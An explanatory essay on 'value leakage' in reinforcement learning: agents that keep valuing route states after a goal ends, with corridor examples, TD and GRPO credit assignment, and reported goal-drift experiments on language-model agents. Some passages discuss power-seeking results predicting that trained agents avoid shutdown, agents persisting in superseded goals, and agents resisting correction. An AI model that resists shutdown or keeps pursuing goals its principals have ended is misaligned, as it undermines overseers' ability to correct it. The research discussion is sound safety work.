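# Value leakage in reinforcement learning: when an agent comes to prize the route as well as the goal

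## Reward, value and how credit travels back from a goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score instead of from examples of correct behaviour. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The score usually comes late. A chess program wins or loses after dozens of moves and has to work out which of them contributed to the result. One way is to assign value to positions that tend to lead to a win. Value leakage, a descriptive phrase rather than an established technical term, occurs when the program keeps valuing such positions beyond what they contribute to its goals.

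The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent (the program that learns) occupies a *state*, a description of its situation complete enough that the past adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next. The agent chooses an *action*, and the environment then produces a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each available action. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with the later ones marked down:

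return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. A reward two steps away is multiplied by γ, a reward three steps away by γ², and so on. The *value* of a state under a given policy is the average return the agent would get if it started in that state and followed that policy.

Reward and value are easy to confuse in ordinary speech, but almost everything that follows depends on the distinction. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat reward as primary and value as secondary, since a value is only a prediction of rewards: "Without rewards there could be no values." But they add that agents choose by value. A good agent heads for the state with the highest value, not the one with the highest immediate reward, because that collects the most reward in the long run.

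### A corridor with one reward

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five states, s0 to s4, with a goal G at the far end. It starts in s0 and can step towards G or away from it (a step back from s0 leaves it where it is). Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run). Every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. G is the target state, which the designer wants the agent to reach for its own sake. States s0 to s4 are route states, which matter only because they lie on the way to G.

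Only reaching G gives a reward, but the earlier states have value because they lead to it. For an agent that walks straight to G, s4 has value 1 because the reward is one step away. Each further step back multiplies the value by 0.9, so s3 has value 0.9, s2 has 0.81, s1 has 0.729 and s0 has 0.6561. G itself has value 0 because the episode ends there and no more reward can come.

Each of these numbers is 0.9 times the next one along, which is a special case of the Bellman equation:

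V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every action a, next state s′ and reward r. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a in state s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the environment then produces s′ and r. The value of a state is therefore the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Nothing in the corridor is random, so the sum has one term, and V(s3) = 0 + 0.9 × V(s4) = 0.9. Sutton and Barto point out that a policy's value function is the only solution to its Bellman equation. Adding 0.1, or any other bonus, to V(s2) alone would break the equation at s2, because V(s2) would no longer equal the next reward plus the discounted value of s3.

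The choice of discount factor, γ, affects which route the agent prefers. Murphy (2024), in the technical overview *Reinforcement Learning*, varies γ in a shorter corridor of the same kind. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, and everywhere else the agent has no reason to prefer one direction. At γ = 1, the agent cares about distant rewards as much as near ones, so from the middle of the corridor both directions look equally good, since it can always turn round and reach the goal eventually. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value. Discounting makes the agent prefer sooner reward, and in a task like this one it also makes the values increase towards the goal.

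### Filling in the table from experience

An agent that does not know the layout has to estimate those values from its own trips. Monte Carlo learning updates the estimates after the episode ends, moving the estimate for each visited state towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning updates them during the episode, using later estimates to correct earlier ones. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but, after 25 minutes, is stuck in a jam with perhaps another 25 to go. The commuter can revise the original guess towards 50 minutes before getting home.

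The rule for the simplest version, which the agent applies after every step from s to s′, is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate for s and a better one that combines the reward just received with the current estimate for the next state. The step size α is the fraction of that gap that the agent closes in one update.

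Start the corridor's table at zero, set α to 0.5, and let the agent walk from s0 to G on every trip. On the first trip the early steps change nothing, because each compares one zero with another. The step into G brings a reward of 1 where the table predicted 0, and s4 moves halfway, to 0.5. On the second trip, the step from s3 to s4 meets an estimate that is no longer zero. Its target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and s3 rises by half of that, to 0.225. Then s4 closes half of its own remaining gap and reaches 0.75. The next trips carry on in the same way:

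| After trip | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| True value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |

Value moves back one state per trip, so s0 gets none until the fifth. A Monte Carlo learner with the same step size would have put 0.328 on s0 after a single trip. But in an environment with randomness, Monte Carlo estimates are noisy, because the return from a long run adds up many chance events. Methods between the two look several steps ahead before using a stored estimate, which carries a late reward back more than one state per trip. Sutton and Barto report that temporal-difference learning usually converges faster than Monte Carlo in practice on tasks with randomness, though nobody has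 proved that it must.

This backward spread is correct, because it makes the value estimates satisfy the Bellman equation one entry at a time. It also makes the agent effective. If value stayed where the reward was, an agent in s0 would have no reason to prefer forward or back and would wander at random. A random walk from s0 takes 30 steps on average to reach G, while the direct route takes 5. In a corridor of fifty states, the figures are 2,550 and 50. The agent must find the goal by chance once before there is any value to spread, but after that it doesn't have to find it by chance every time.

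To act on such estimates without knowing where each action leads, the agent can store a value for each action in each state instead of one per state. Q-learning, a widely used temporal-difference method, does this and bases its update on the best action available in the next state. Murphy runs it on the shorter corridor with a step size of 1, and the forward steps gain values of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 over three episodes. Some backward steps gain value too, because an agent that steps back can still turn round and collect the reward, but their values are lower because the reward comes later.

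These estimates provably settle on the true values under certain conditions. According to Sutton and Barto, the table version of temporal-difference learning is certain to converge for a fixed policy if the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule. Q-learning also needs the agent to keep trying every action in every state, because an entry in a plain table changes only when the agent passes through the state it belongs to. Both results assume that the task stays the same, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists non-stationarity, meaning rules or rewards that change over time, among the things that can break the underlying model.

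### Credit without a table of states

An action can have a high value without deserving credit for the outcome. Marvin Minsky raised the credit assignment problem in 1961, asking how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the value of an action as the field's main stand-in for its influence on the outcome, and gives a small example in which the two differ. An agent makes several choices in a row, but only the first determines whether it will get a reward of 1. After a good first choice, every state the agent passes through has a high value, even though nothing it does there affects the reward.

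The *advantage* of an action deals with this. It is the value of taking that action minus the value of the state. In the example, every choice after the first has an advantage of zero. In the corridor, for an agent that otherwise walks straight to G, a step forward from s2 is worth 0.81 and a step back 0.6561. The step back therefore has an advantage of about −0.15, even though its value is well above zero.

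Policy-gradient methods use this quantity, or some rougher version of it, to adjust the policy directly. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, nowadays usually the weights of a neural network. For each action a that the agent took in a state s, training moves the weights in the direction

A · ∇θ log π(a|s)

The gradient term points towards weights that make action a more likely in state s, and A is the estimated advantage. The update makes actions more likely if they went better than expected and less likely if they went worse. The method needs an estimate of A, but it doesn't have to store values for states.

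At present, this matters most for language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the reward often comes only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. One common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic (a learned value function) alongside the policy. The critic gives PPO a separate advantage for each token (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

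Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the group. If one response out of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, classes this credit as coarse and PPO's token-by-token credit as finer but only approximate.

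Because credit is this coarse, the tokens in any pointless detour the correct response took also get an advantage of 1.73. Over many samples, the updates to choices that made no difference should roughly cancel, because the same choices also appear in failed responses, but they may not cancel in any one batch. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proposes estimating how much each token influenced the final answer and distributing the response's advantage accordingly, still without a critic.

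In the corridor, one can look up the value of s3, which is 0.9. A language model trained with GRPO has no such list of state values. Past rewards have changed its weights so that certain steps are more likely, but no entry records whether a step became likely because it leads to the goal or for some other reason.

### Values in store and values on demand

Tables, critics and trained policies all belong to *model-free* learning, in which the agent acts on what it has retained from past experience without working out what will happen next. A *model-based* agent keeps a description of the environment that specifies which state follows from which action and what reward comes with it. It uses this description to plan, which Sutton and Barto define as deciding on a course of action by considering possible future situations before experiencing them.

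For the corridor, such a model is short, containing facts like "forward from s3 leads to s4" and the fact that entering G gives a reward of 1. From these the agent can calculate values by value iteration, which starts every value at zero and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all states at once, using the best action in place of the policy's average. The first sweep gives s4 its value of 1, the second gives s3 its 0.9, and after five sweeps all five values are exact. Murphy shows that, in general, each sweep reduces the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size. The agent does all this without taking a step, whereas the temporal-difference learner had a value of 0.021 for s0 after five real trips.

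Both agents assign s3 a value of 0.9, but they obtain it differently. The planner calculates it from the entry for G each time, so changing that entry changes the next calculation for every state in the corridor. The other agent looks up a stored value learned on earlier trips, without consulting the entry for G. Withdrawing a goal therefore affects the two designs differently.

Planning on demand takes much more computation. Exact calculation becomes intractable when the state has many parts that can vary independently, and a planner with a wrong model will plan for the wrong environment. Real systems therefore mix the approaches, and Sutton and Barto describe a spectrum from low-level trial and error to deliberate planning. A system called a planner is still using stored values if it saves the results of value iteration and acts on them a week later, and those values are only as current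 as its last sweep.

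## What counts as leaked value

Suppose the designer of the corridor removes the reward for entering G and opens a door beside s0 that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. A planner that recalculates its values takes the door. An agent that acts on its old table still has 0.6561 stored for s0, which is more than 0.5. It therefore passes up the door and walks five steps to G through states that no longer lead to any reward.

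The excess in that table is leaked value, which is any value a route state retains, or reward it yields, beyond what it contributes to the current goals. The current goals are those of whoever set the task, even if the agent has come to pursue others.

### Testing for it

Anyone who can change the task can test for a leak by withdrawing the goal, satisfying it, or opening a second route that is just as good. The test is whether the agent still gives up something else, such as reward, energy or time, to reach the old route state. If reaching that state requires no sacrifice, the test is weak, because an agent with nothing better to do may wander through s3 by chance.

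The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone without leaked value, who stops caring about the means when the goal disappears. A person who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate there, and takes the keys out again. The keys mattered only because of the drive, and the drive only because of the chocolate. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* gives a similar example in which the goal is achieved. Its narrator cares only about baking one chocolate cake, wants cocoa powder only insofar as it helps with the cake, and wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done.

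Whether a reinforcement learner can pass the satisfaction test depends on its state description. Suppose G gives its reward only once a day. If the state includes whether the agent has already collected today's reward, the table has separate entries for s3 before and after collection, and ordinary learning gives the later entry its correct, lower value. If the state leaves this out, the table has a single entry for both situations. That entry settles between the two correct values, so it is too high once the agent has collected the reward.

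If we add a parallel corridor of the same length that bypasses s3, and put a penalty of 0.05 on the old one, an agent that values s3 only as a way to G should switch. But a table agent that has never walked the new corridor has zeros for it, so it will stay on the old route and incur the penalty. Its entry of 0.9 for s3 is still correct, since s3 still leads to G, but it hasn't learned the value of the new corridor. The agent needs practice on both routes before the test can show whether value has leaked.

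### Measuring it

For an agent that stores values, the size of the leak at a state s is

L(s) = V_stored(s) − V_now(s)

V_stored(s) is the value the agent has on file and acts on. V_now(s) is the value of s under the reward that now applies, for an agent that behaves as well as possible. With G closed and the door open, the best an agent in s3 can do is walk back three steps and take the door, which is worth 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.365. The whole corridor looks like this:

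| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| Value now | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| L | 0.156 | 0.279 | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.672 |

The leak is largest next to G, where the old values were highest and the door is furthest away.

Before the designer closed G, every L in the fully trained table was zero. The table agent and the planner had the same values, took the same steps and collected the same reward, so nobody could have predicted from their results which one would fail later. L compares the agent's stored values with a reward that somebody else sets, so changing the reward can create a leak without changing any of those values. A perfect record in training is weak evidence that an agent will give up a goal when the goal ends.

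L can also be negative when learning is unfinished. After five trips in the earlier example, the learner had stored a value of 0.021 for s0, whose true value was 0.656, so L was about −0.635. A positive L can come from ordinary error too, so it counts as leaked value only if the excess arose because the state had been a means to something.

### Three places where the leak can sit

The corridor agent has *stale value*, a stored estimate that is out of date because the goal has ended or changed. The estimate may be in a table, a critic or the saved results of a planner's last sweep. A delivery robot that keeps driving to a loading bay after the depot has moved could have the same problem. New experience under the new reward will correct the estimate, but the agent loses reward while gathering that experience, and the estimate stays wrong if the designer has stopped training the agent.

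With *conflated reward*, the mistake is in the reward function, which rewards route states as if they were ends. Suppose a hospital robot is meant to bring medicine to patients. Its designer notices that nurses always visit the pharmacy first, and adds a reward for entering it. The robot then goes there even when nobody has ordered anything. Its stored values may be exactly right for the reward function in use, in which case L is zero if V_now is computed from that same function. The leak shows up only if V_now is computed from a reward function that reflects what people want, which here gives nothing for an empty-handed visit. More training reduces stale value, but it makes this robot better at visiting the pharmacy.

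In *adopted means*, the trained policy pursues a route state for its own sake, as when an agent that learned to open chests goes on gathering keys after the last chest is open. This can happen even when the reward was correct throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that optimising a model for a reward does not guarantee that the model will pursue that reward rather than a proxy for it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as the set of goals consistent with the rewards the agent got in training, and assumes that the agent learns some goal from that set. In the corridor, "enter G" and "pass through s4 and then enter G" are both in the set, because every trip that reached G passed through s4. More trips along the same corridor will not separate the two goals, but a second route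 that avoids s4 will.

Some policies, such as the language models trained with GRPO, have no stored values from which to calculate L. The test still works for them, and it also gives a rough measure, which is the largest reward the agent will give up to reach the old route state minus what that state is worth now.

An agent can have more than one of these faults. A robot with a badly chosen reward for visiting the pharmacy may also have an out-of-date estimate of where the pharmacy is. Telling the faults apart matters mainly because each requires a different repair. Stale value requires fresh estimates, conflated reward requires a different reward function, and adopted means require training situations in which pursuing the means and pursuing the goal lead to different behaviour.

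### Cases at the edge

A robot charges its battery to deliver a parcel, and the customer cancels. If the next job is an inspection that also needs a full battery, the robot should still value the charge. Suppose a charged battery had a stored value of 0.9 for the delivery and is worth 0.7 for the inspection, while a flat one is worth nothing. Then L is 0.2. A robot that gives up 0.5 elsewhere to charge is behaving sensibly, but one that gives up 0.8 is giving up too much because of the cancelled delivery. An agent that still gives up value to reach a state therefore shows leakage only if it gives up more than the state is now worth.

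The same correction deals with goals that may come back. Take the corridor without the door, and suppose there is a one in five chance that the designer will restore G's reward before the agent's next move, and otherwise never. Being in s3 is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and an entry of 0.9 has an L of 0.72. V_now has to use the real chance of the reward's return, or the best estimate available to the people who set the task. If it used the agent's own estimate, an agent that was certain of every goal's return could keep all its old values and have no leak by definition. Remembering how to get to G, in case someone asks again, is harmless because the agent can do so while giving the route no value today.

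Some states matter both as a means and as an end. For example, s2 might lie on the way to G, while the designer also wants s2 inspected daily and gives a reward of 0.3 for the day's first visit. When G closes, an agent in s1 should still give up as much as 0.3 to enter s2, and anything it would give up beyond that is leaked value. The leaked value is easy to calculate here because the designer specified the 0.3. It is much harder to calculate for a person who cycled to work for years and still cycles after retiring, because watching her ride doesn't show whether she liked cycling all along or kept the habit after it stopped serving its purpose.

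### Two neighbouring ideas

An agent that seeks power, money or spare batteries may have no leaked value. *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* describes instrumental convergence, an idea it traces to Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), as the tendency of rational agents to pursue means that are useful for a wide range of objectives. Such an agent values the means because it still needs them, so L is zero. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* proves that, under its assumptions, a trained agent that can choose in a new situation whether to shut down is likely to avoid it. This result does not require the agent to value any means it no longer needs, since staying switched on can serve whatever goal it has learned.

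In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an agent values a means for itself or only for the goals it serves. If the means helps with nearly every task, one of the agent's current goals will nearly always justify seeking it, and removing a single goal will change very little. The tester would have to remove all of the goals, or make the means so hard to obtain that no remaining goal could justify seeking it.

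The other related concept, "leakage propagation", has a confusingly similar name. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*: a neural network's errors spread value to the wrong states while the goal stays the same. Their agent moves at random around a two-dimensional map with walls it cannot cross and one or more circular reward zones. A network that receives only the agent's coordinates estimates the value of each position from 100 recorded trajectories. The researchers compare its estimates with near-exact values, obtained by simulating 1,000 trajectories from every point on a grid.

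The network tends to give similar values to two points on either side of a wall because their coordinates are almost the same, even though one may be next to the reward and the other a long walk from it or cut off entirely. With Monte Carlo learning, this error mostly stays in a narrow band along the wall, but with temporal-difference learning it spreads, because each estimate serves as the target for its neighbours. On a map with two separate rooms and a reward only in the lower one, the temporal-difference network overestimated the value of the upper room, which should be zero everywhere.

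Penedones and colleagues also prove that this must happen in a simple case. The states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and every true value is zero, but the network is stuck with a wrong value α at state 0. From any other state, the agent moves one step away from 0 with probability p, which is below one half, and one step towards it with probability q = 1 − p. Temporal-difference learning then settles on

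v(s) = α rˢ, where r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

Each step away from state 0 multiplies the error by the same factor r. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, r is about 0.73, and about 5% of the error is left ten states away. With γ = 0.99, r is about 0.96 and 64% is left. As γ approaches 1, the error hardly shrinks with distance.

Transforming the coordinates by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall were far apart greatly reduced the error. Representations that a network learned from the trajectories helped less. The experiments cover only random walks on small maps, and the paper does not claim that its remedies extend to more complex inputs.

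These errors make L positive in the upper room, which has no path to the reward, even before the goal changes. With stale value, the values of route states are correct until the goal changes. Measuring L before and after the change distinguishes the two problems. A real network can have both, and a wrong value that spreads from a wall can mislead the agent as easily as one left over from an old goal.

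### Whether learned agents have ends and means at all

The definition relies on a distinction between states that matter for themselves and states that matter for what they lead to. A learned agent may not contain that distinction. The 0.9 stored for s3 is the same kind of number as every other entry in the table, and it has no label showing which goal it came from.

One argument extends this to the brain. On this view, the brain is a learner that scores thoughts and acts on those with high scores, and the scoring works the same way whether a thought is attractive in itself or for its consequences. Suppose someone with a new phone takes it out to check Twitter. At first, only the checking has any appeal. After enough repetitions, credit assignment gives some appeal to taking out the phone, and the person starts reaching for it without knowing why. The argument is about brain algorithms and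 doesn't settle whether engineers could build a machine that tags each valued concept with the source of its value. Whether such tags would work is still speculative.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* agrees that the human mind keeps poor track of the difference between the two, but maintains that the difference is perfectly sharp. In the essay's simplest decision system, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and one can't turn into the other any more than wind speed can turn into temperature. Instrumental value enters this system only when the planner needs a shortcut. If being in state B leads to C however one got to B, a planner whose goal is C can save effort by first working out how to reach B. The shortcut works only while B still leads to C regardless of the route. Being in a car usually helps one get to the shop, for example, but it may not if one got in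 by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

The essay calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programming term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details beneath it. It advises discarding the cached value when that happens. "Leaky abstraction" is the closest earlier wording to "value leakage".

Another proposal distinguishes two meanings of "goal". A *success metric* is the quantity used to judge results during learning, such as the output of a reward function. A *target state* is any state that the trained agent's actions aim at. Elsewhere in this report, the term has a narrower meaning, a state that a designer wants the agent to reach. Under the proposal's definitions, ends and means are both target states, and both normally come from optimising the success metric. The distinction between ends and means applies only to agents that plan in terms of ends and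 the steps towards them, which probably includes people and excludes fruit flies. The proposal explains how an agent could adopt a means even under a correct reward, since the reward shapes what the agent aims at but is not itself the aim. It also separates learning from acting. An agent can revise its aims while it is still learning, but it keeps the aims it has when training stops.

A more radical view is that values accumulate. People start with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become values themselves, and people find further strategies for achieving those. On this view, asking which goals are really final is like asking which genes are. The genes for chlorophyll would be very hard to replace because they evolved early and so much now depends on them, but that doesn't mean the rest of the plant exists to pass them on. It would be better to ask which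 goals control which others, and which are easiest to replace.

A sympathetic reply compares goals to an organisation in which a founder hires people, who hire more people, until there are six layers of management. An agent usually drops a subgoal that stops helping, but some subgoals become hard to drop, just as some staff become hard to fire, and they may end up overriding the original goal. The comparison fits adopted means well because it distinguishes ends from means but allows the distinction to weaken over time.

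Critics of the radical view have good counterexamples. Many people work for years at a job that serves their other goals but never come to love it, which should be rare if means regularly became ends. People also sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, even though it hasn't been useful for anything, so ends don't have to begin as means. Critics also object that someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop on learning that it isn't, while someone who likes the taste has no such reason to stop. This is the withdrawal test with a changed belief instead of a changed reward.

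The definition of leaked value does not depend on which side is right. It requires a statement of the ends from outside the agent, and some way to change those ends and watch what the agent does. A table with no internal distinction between ends and means can still have an L of 0.536 at s3. The missing distinction contributes to the leak, because a number stored without its purpose cannot lapse when the purpose does. The jobs nobody loves also suggest that value leaks into some means and not others, so one has to measure it case by case.

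The definition requires a statement, from outside the agent, of which things are ends. In the corridor, the designer can say that G is an end and s3 is not. Nobody has such a list of ends for a person, and the trainers of a large language model may have only a partial one. Without the list, the test can still show that someone keeps giving things up for something after its old purpose has gone, but it can't show whether this is leaked value or simply a taste for the thing itself.

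## Why preferences that should end are exposed to it

A *temporary preference* is one that should lapse when the agent finishes its task, or when someone cancels or replaces that task. An assistant that takes instructions may acquire dozens of these preferences in a day, while an agent with one permanent goal may never have to unlearn anything.

What the agent should do then depends on how the task ended. A robot that has delivered a parcel should stop giving anything up to reach the customer's door, but it should leave the parcel there. If the customer cancels halfway, the robot should stop, and it may also have to take the parcel back to the depot. If a new task replaces the old one, the agent should drop the old aim but keep any work or knowledge the new task can use. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a paper on the server software behind AI agents, gives the example of a user who interrupts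 a coding agent to tell it to keep the existing programming interface and change only the code behind it. Output from the abandoned plan must no longer reach the user, but the agent should keep the work it has already done processing files that both plans need.

Designers want some of an agent's preferences to end because people change their minds and often notice a mistake in an instruction only when they see where it leads. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives another reason. Training works by changing an agent's goals, so an agent that resisted training would keep whatever half-learned goal it had at the time.

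Agents still often handle mid-task changes poorly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 165 web tasks and interrupted them with messages that added a requirement, made a correction or removed a detail. None of the messages cancelled a task outright. By default, the message came 60% of the way through the agent's original run. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six and since superseded, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest model completed about 23%. These figures don't show how often an agent was still following the old instruction, because it would have failed some tasks anyway.

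### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting trouble when a goal ends goes as follows:

1. A reinforcement learner finds its way to a goal by giving value to route states.
2. It stores that value apart from the goal.
3. Ending the goal does not itself change what the agent has stored.
4. The agent acts on what it has stored.
5. So its conduct outlasts the goal.

The corridor's table agent satisfies all four premises by design. Other agents may not.

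Some learners, such as pure planners and language models trained with GRPO, keep no values for route states. But few planners can work everything out from scratch. An agent trying to invent a better microscope may realise that a smaller laser would make one possible, and it then needs some way to mark the laser as worth pursuing while it works. The premise holds only in a weaker form for a model trained with GRPO, because past rewards have made the steps along the route more likely without giving any state a value.

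Language-model agents also look like an exception to the claim about storage. The user writes the goal in the prompt, the model reads it before each action, and anyone who can edit the prompt can end the preference. Goal-conditioned values and successor representations use a similar idea within the value function.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents drop a temporary goal on time. They looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent objective. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund whose standing goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it held. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund met a condition such as holding $5 billion in assets, and then to return to the standing goal and sell the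 fund's high-emission stocks.

All four models drifted further from the standing goal after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and at worst it kept a small share of its old stocks. Across the models, drift scores were higher for failing to sell old stocks than for buying the wrong new ones, so an agent could follow the right goal in its next purchase and still hold stocks it had bought under the old goal.

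The drift did not come from stale value in a learned estimate, because the models' weights did not change during a run. Arike and colleagues looked for the cause in the text the models read. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that the models were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier actions, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

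Newer models do better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the two goals swapped. Later models consistently recognised when the temporary goal had ended, and most then followed the standing goal closely, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. The researchers also had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, ten quarters after the end of a 32-quarter temporary phase. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the whole fund into line with the standing goal within ten more quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks, although their instructions covered the entire budget.

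In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the standing goal partway through without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. The models that failed may have missed the edit, or detected it and kept to the old goal anyway. In either case, writing the goal in the prompt weakens the storage premise but does not refute it, because the record of past actions can also store a goal.

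A model-based agent that learns a reward is gone should revise its plans everywhere, so the claim that ending a goal leaves the store unchanged might seem to apply only to agents that can't plan. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of this, adapted from experiments on rodents and people. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test.

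The test environment has two end points. The first gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, so from most places the agent should head for the first. The experimenters then cut the first reward to 1. In the next phase of training, the agent always starts in a small zone around the first end point and cannot leave the zone without ending the episode. It can learn there that the reward has shrunk, but it gets no new experience of anywhere else. The agent passes the test if it now heads for the second end point when it starts outside the zone.

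Sarsa(λ), a model-free temporal-difference method, kept heading for the old end point. Two of three simple planners also failed, although all three had performed about equally well before the change. One of these recalculated only the value of the state it was in, so the values outside the zone never changed. The other predicted two steps ahead, assuming it would behave as it had in the past. The planner that passed looked one step ahead and recalculated states picked at random from the whole environment. The two that failed scored even worse than Sarsa(λ) because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa(λ) collected the reward of 1.

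PlaNet and DreamerV2, planners from 2019 and 2020 that use neural networks, also failed a version of the test with a simulated robot arm. Both learn from a large buffer of past experience. With the old experience still in the buffer, DreamerV2 overestimated the reduced reward. When Wan and colleagues cleared the buffer, it learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere. They report similar results for PlaNet. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes forgetting only locally as a remedy. Wan and colleagues did get a planner with a simpler, linear representation to adapt almost perfectly. Planning can therefore make the premise false, but only if the agent also revises its saved values for places it isn't visiting.

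An agent does not have to act on what it has stored. A shopper who plans to buy chocolate cancels the trip on learning that there is none, but one who goes out of habit may go anyway. Software around the agent can also step in. In *Serving a Revisable World*, for example, the server blocks output from a plan that has been replaced by another. This works if the software can identify which actions belong to the old task. It helps less with a delivery robot that accepts every new job but still drives past the old depot on the way.

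Even if every premise holds, the agent's behavior may persist only briefly after the goal is gone, because each fruitless trip also corrects the agent's estimates. The time this correction takes can be calculated exactly for the corridor.

### The corridor after G stops paying

The designer removes the reward for entering G. Instead of the door from the earlier example, s0 now gives the agent a reward of 0.05 for each step it waits there. Waiting indefinitely is worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9² × 0.05 + … = 0.5.

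For simplicity, suppose that the agent already has the correct figure for waiting, chooses only in s0, and walks all the way to G once it sets out. Entering G still ends the trip and returns the agent to s0. The agent sets out if 0.9 × V(s1) is more than 0.5. It continues to learn by the temporal-difference rule, with a step size of 0.5.

| After trip | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Setting out (0.9 × s1) |
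|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.675 | 0.250 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.450 | 0.125 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.063 | 0.615 |
| 5 | 0.592 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.031 | 0.533 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.016 | 0.431 |

The correction moves back one state per trip, just as the reward originally did, so the first three trips don't change the value that determines whether the agent sets out. After the sixth trip, that value is below 0.5 and the agent stays put, having walked 30 steps for nothing and missed 1.5 in reward. With a step size of 0.1, it would make 26 trips before stopping. If the designer has switched learning off, the agent never stops, because the value stays at 0.656, above 0.5.

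A planner that is told about the change stays in s0 from the start. A planner that isn't told, but corrects its entry for G after one visit, makes one trip.

The table agent has stopped making trips to G, but its table still holds a value of about 0.48 at s1. That value will stay there because the agent no longer visits s1 to update it. As a forecast of what the agent would get by walking on to G, it should be zero. The leak L at s1 is only about 0.03, since an agent in s1 could turn back and wait in s0, which is worth 0.45 from there. But the agent didn't learn the 0.48 from that option, and the leftover value can still affect what it does. If the designer cuts the reward for waiting to 0.04 a step, waiting is worth 0.4 while setting out still looks worth 0.431, so the agent makes a seventh trip to a goal whose reward ended long ago.

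### Persistence and resistance

The corridor agent *persists*, meaning it keeps going to the old route states after the goal has ended, but it does nothing to protect the goal. An agent that *resists* acts to stop people from ending or changing its goal. Persistence wastes effort and may do damage, but people can usually correct it by retraining the agent or switching it off. Resistance is more serious because it interferes with that correction.

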